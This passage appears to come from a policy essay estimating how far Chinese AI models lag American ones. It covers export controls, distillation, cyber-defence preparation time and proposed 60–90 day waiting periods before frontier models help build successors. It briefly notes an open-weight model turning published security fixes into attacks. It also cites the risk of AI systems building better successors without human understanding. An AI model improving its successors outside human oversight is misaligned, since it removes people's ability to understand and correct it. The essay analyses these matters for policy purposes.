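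Since early 2025, the gap has grown in the WeirdML team's data but shrunk on AISI's cyber tests. In November 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, and linked this to export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Nine months would be at the top of the ordinary range, and it would be hard to tell which policy had caused it because both were taking effect at once.

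Anthropic believes that stopping both evasion and distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic cites a study that estimates America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector under tighter restrictions. With an 11-fold gap, no copying and no secrets, the lag would be 11.6 months, so the lower figure is plausible. Even if Chinese compute stopped growing, the lag would be only 16 months. A 24-month lead would also require secrets worth more than 3x, or a compute gap that kept widening. Anthropic forecasts that the gap will widen as AI takes over more of the research.

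Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones, so it benefits from these policies. Its argument for export controls is also in tension with its later argument against relying on compute thresholds. In May it wrote that most gains in capability had historically come from using more compute, while in December Kaplan said that algorithms had dominated in recent years. Both statements can be true, since they cover different periods and research on algorithms needs chips for experiments. But if recent gains come mostly from algorithms, the controls must work largely by slowing research, which would take longer to affect catch-up time than limiting the size of training runs would.

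Another argument for controls doesn't depend on the lag. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones on capability, but argued that this comparison misses America's advantage in total compute. A country with more chips can run more copies of an equally good model. On this view, a lag of zero would not show that the controls had failed, because they would mainly limit how much AI China could use.

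### The lag as time to prepare

For network defenders, the reason for a lag matters less than how long it will last. Pilz, Heim and Brown define a "critical period" as the time between a leader's discovery of a harmful capability and its spread to malicious users. They suggest that governments use this period to get information from the large developers and build defences.

Defenders can use that time to fix security bugs. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, and says that with access to the model, the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Organisations without access had less time to prepare. Fixes also have to reach users. GLM-5.3 can turn published Firefox fixes into attacks, so a slow update can leave people exposed to a bug that defenders have already found.

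Defenders should plan around Epoch AI's cyber lag of six to seven months rather than its general lag of four, because an open-weight model can come close to the frontier on a general index while remaining well behind at attacking networks, as Kimi K3 did. A developer could also train a model specifically for security work, and its cyber skills would then arrive before defenders could anticipate them from its general score.

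If the median lag is 6.5 months and the survival curve used earlier for forecasts is about right, one capability in ten will reach downloadable models within 3.1 months. A defender who wants a 90% chance of finishing in time should therefore plan for about three months rather than the middle of the range. Waiting for more evidence would be a mistake, because nobody can recall the weights once they are released.

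An open-weight lag is also a poor measure of when the most capable attackers will have a capability. Anthropic reports that Chinese developers seem to be keeping their best models private. If that continues, a Chinese state agency could have a capability well before it appears in an open-weight model, and the lag would overstate the time available to defend against that agency.

Extra months help only if defenders can use them. In cybersecurity, they can search for flaws with the stronger model before attackers do. Pilz, Heim and Brown warn that in biology, even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. For a capability like toxin design, a government may have more reason to try to prevent the spread altogether than to prepare for it.

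### Waiting 60 to 90 days

If preparation takes longer than the lag allows, the leaders could slow down. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on developers to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation. One is a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the wait. The rule is meant to prevent AI systems from building ever better successors without human understanding, and it would not by itself stop a developer from selling the new model.

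A company that waited alone would risk its lead over other American developers, since another company's model typically takes the top place on the ECI after about 40 days. That is a good reason to legally require all of them to wait. Anthropic's voluntary trial lasts only 14 days.

A single wait seems unlikely to let followers catch up. If it delayed American developers by the full two to three months and Chinese developers not at all, it would use up half to three quarters of Epoch AI's four-month general lag, but less than half of the eight to ten months that the WeirdML team measured on private benchmarks. Repeating the wait for every new model could add up to a longer delay, though other research could continue in the meantime.

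Lifland has modelled the total delay from a 60 to 90 day wait, assuming the wait began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a model. The median delay was about two months for AI that could fully automate AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months for AI that could do nearly all white-collar work. Both figures are very uncertain. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it continued throughout, would delay the two milestones by about two weeks and four weeks respectively.

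A delay of five months would be longer than Epoch AI's general lag, so the leaders could lose their whole lead if followers continued at full speed. Yet Lifland thinks the proposed delay is too short, because making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress. That is far longer than any American lead, so Lifland thinks the United States would need an agreement with China, and would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate one. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping export controls.

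Parrack is less worried about losing a few months, because America's ninefold lead in total compute is a more durable advantage. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The American developer could therefore match the Chinese developer's research speed with less than a third of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security or serving customers.

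That argument depends on Chinese developers remaining separate. Zakaria estimates that China as a whole has more compute than OpenAI, so if the Chinese government pooled most of it in one project, no single American company would have a 3.5x advantage over it.

### What would the lag be if the leaders slowed?

All these comparisons treat the follower's speed as fixed. tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that this is the mistake in asking how many months Chinese models are behind. They consider a case where the United States can't reach a deal with China but American companies slow down anyway. The important question is then how fast Chinese developers would progress with less American work to borrow.

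They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. The derived part includes smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training tasks, espionage, researchers who return from America, and the use of American models as research tools. They single out distillation because it may contribute a lot and looks comparatively easy to reduce.

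An example shows how much the division matters. If a leader who is six months ahead of a follower works at half speed for a year, the leader makes six months' worth of ordinary progress.

- A fully independent follower makes 12 months' worth and draws level at the end of the year.
- A fully dependent follower can only reproduce what the leader had six months earlier. It spends the first half of the year catching up with the leader's starting point and the second half following at half speed. At the end of the year it is still six months behind.

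Both followers had the same lag before the slowdown. The second case is the hopeful one mtslive describes, in which slowing American models would slow everyone without a treaty. mtslive calls this speculation and notes that a developer could also release new capabilities more slowly while still making progress in private. That would give followers less to copy and preserve the developer's lead, but it would not give safety researchers much extra time.

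Amodei's waiting period could instead shorten the lag, even for a follower that depended heavily on American models, unless the developer also restricted access to its new model. The developer could sell the model during the wait, so a Chinese rival with access could distil it or use it for its own research while the American developer was not allowed to.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a post by someone who works at the AI company Zyphra, disputes that followers are so dependent and argues that losing access to American models would not slow Chinese developers much. According to the post, developers use a stronger model's answers mainly to give their own model a start on a new kind of task. The large gains come later, from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, when the stronger model's answers are of little use.

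A developer can also do without the head start by having its model attempt each problem many times, training it on the successful attempts and repeating the process. A model that solves a problem only 2% of the time has an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. This wastes compute but needs no teacher, and DeepSeek's R1-Zero showed in 2025 that a model could learn to reason without copied examples. Chinese companies could also pay their own experts to write solutions, as American developers do through companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor. The post suggests they distil because it is cheaper.

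The post makes a strong case that a cut-off would not stop Chinese progress. Its case that the cut-off would hardly slow it is weaker. It names varied, hard-to-cheat training tasks as one of the real bottlenecks, and purchased tasks are on tilmanr and Schaeffer's list of American inputs. American models can also help to write tasks and grade answers. And if a developer is short of chips, replacing a cheap method with a wasteful one costs it time. (Zyphra distils other models itself, so the author knows the practice at first hand but also has a reason to defend it.)

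Parrack's compute estimate gives some support to the view that most of Chinese developers' progress could be their own. A 3.5x compute gap between individual developers would by itself cause a lag of about six months, which matches the usual lag. If the estimate is right, Chinese developers gain no more from copying than American developers gain from secrets.

A government considering a slowdown also needs to know whether followers would be set back once or slowed permanently. If a developer has to replace copied answers with its own, a threefold loss of efficiency would set it back 5.3 months, after which it could progress at its old rate. If it depends on American models for each new method, it would fall further behind with every generation, or slow down whenever the leaders did. The government could learn more about which is closer to the truth from how followers progress after losing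 access to American models than from another measurement of today's lag.
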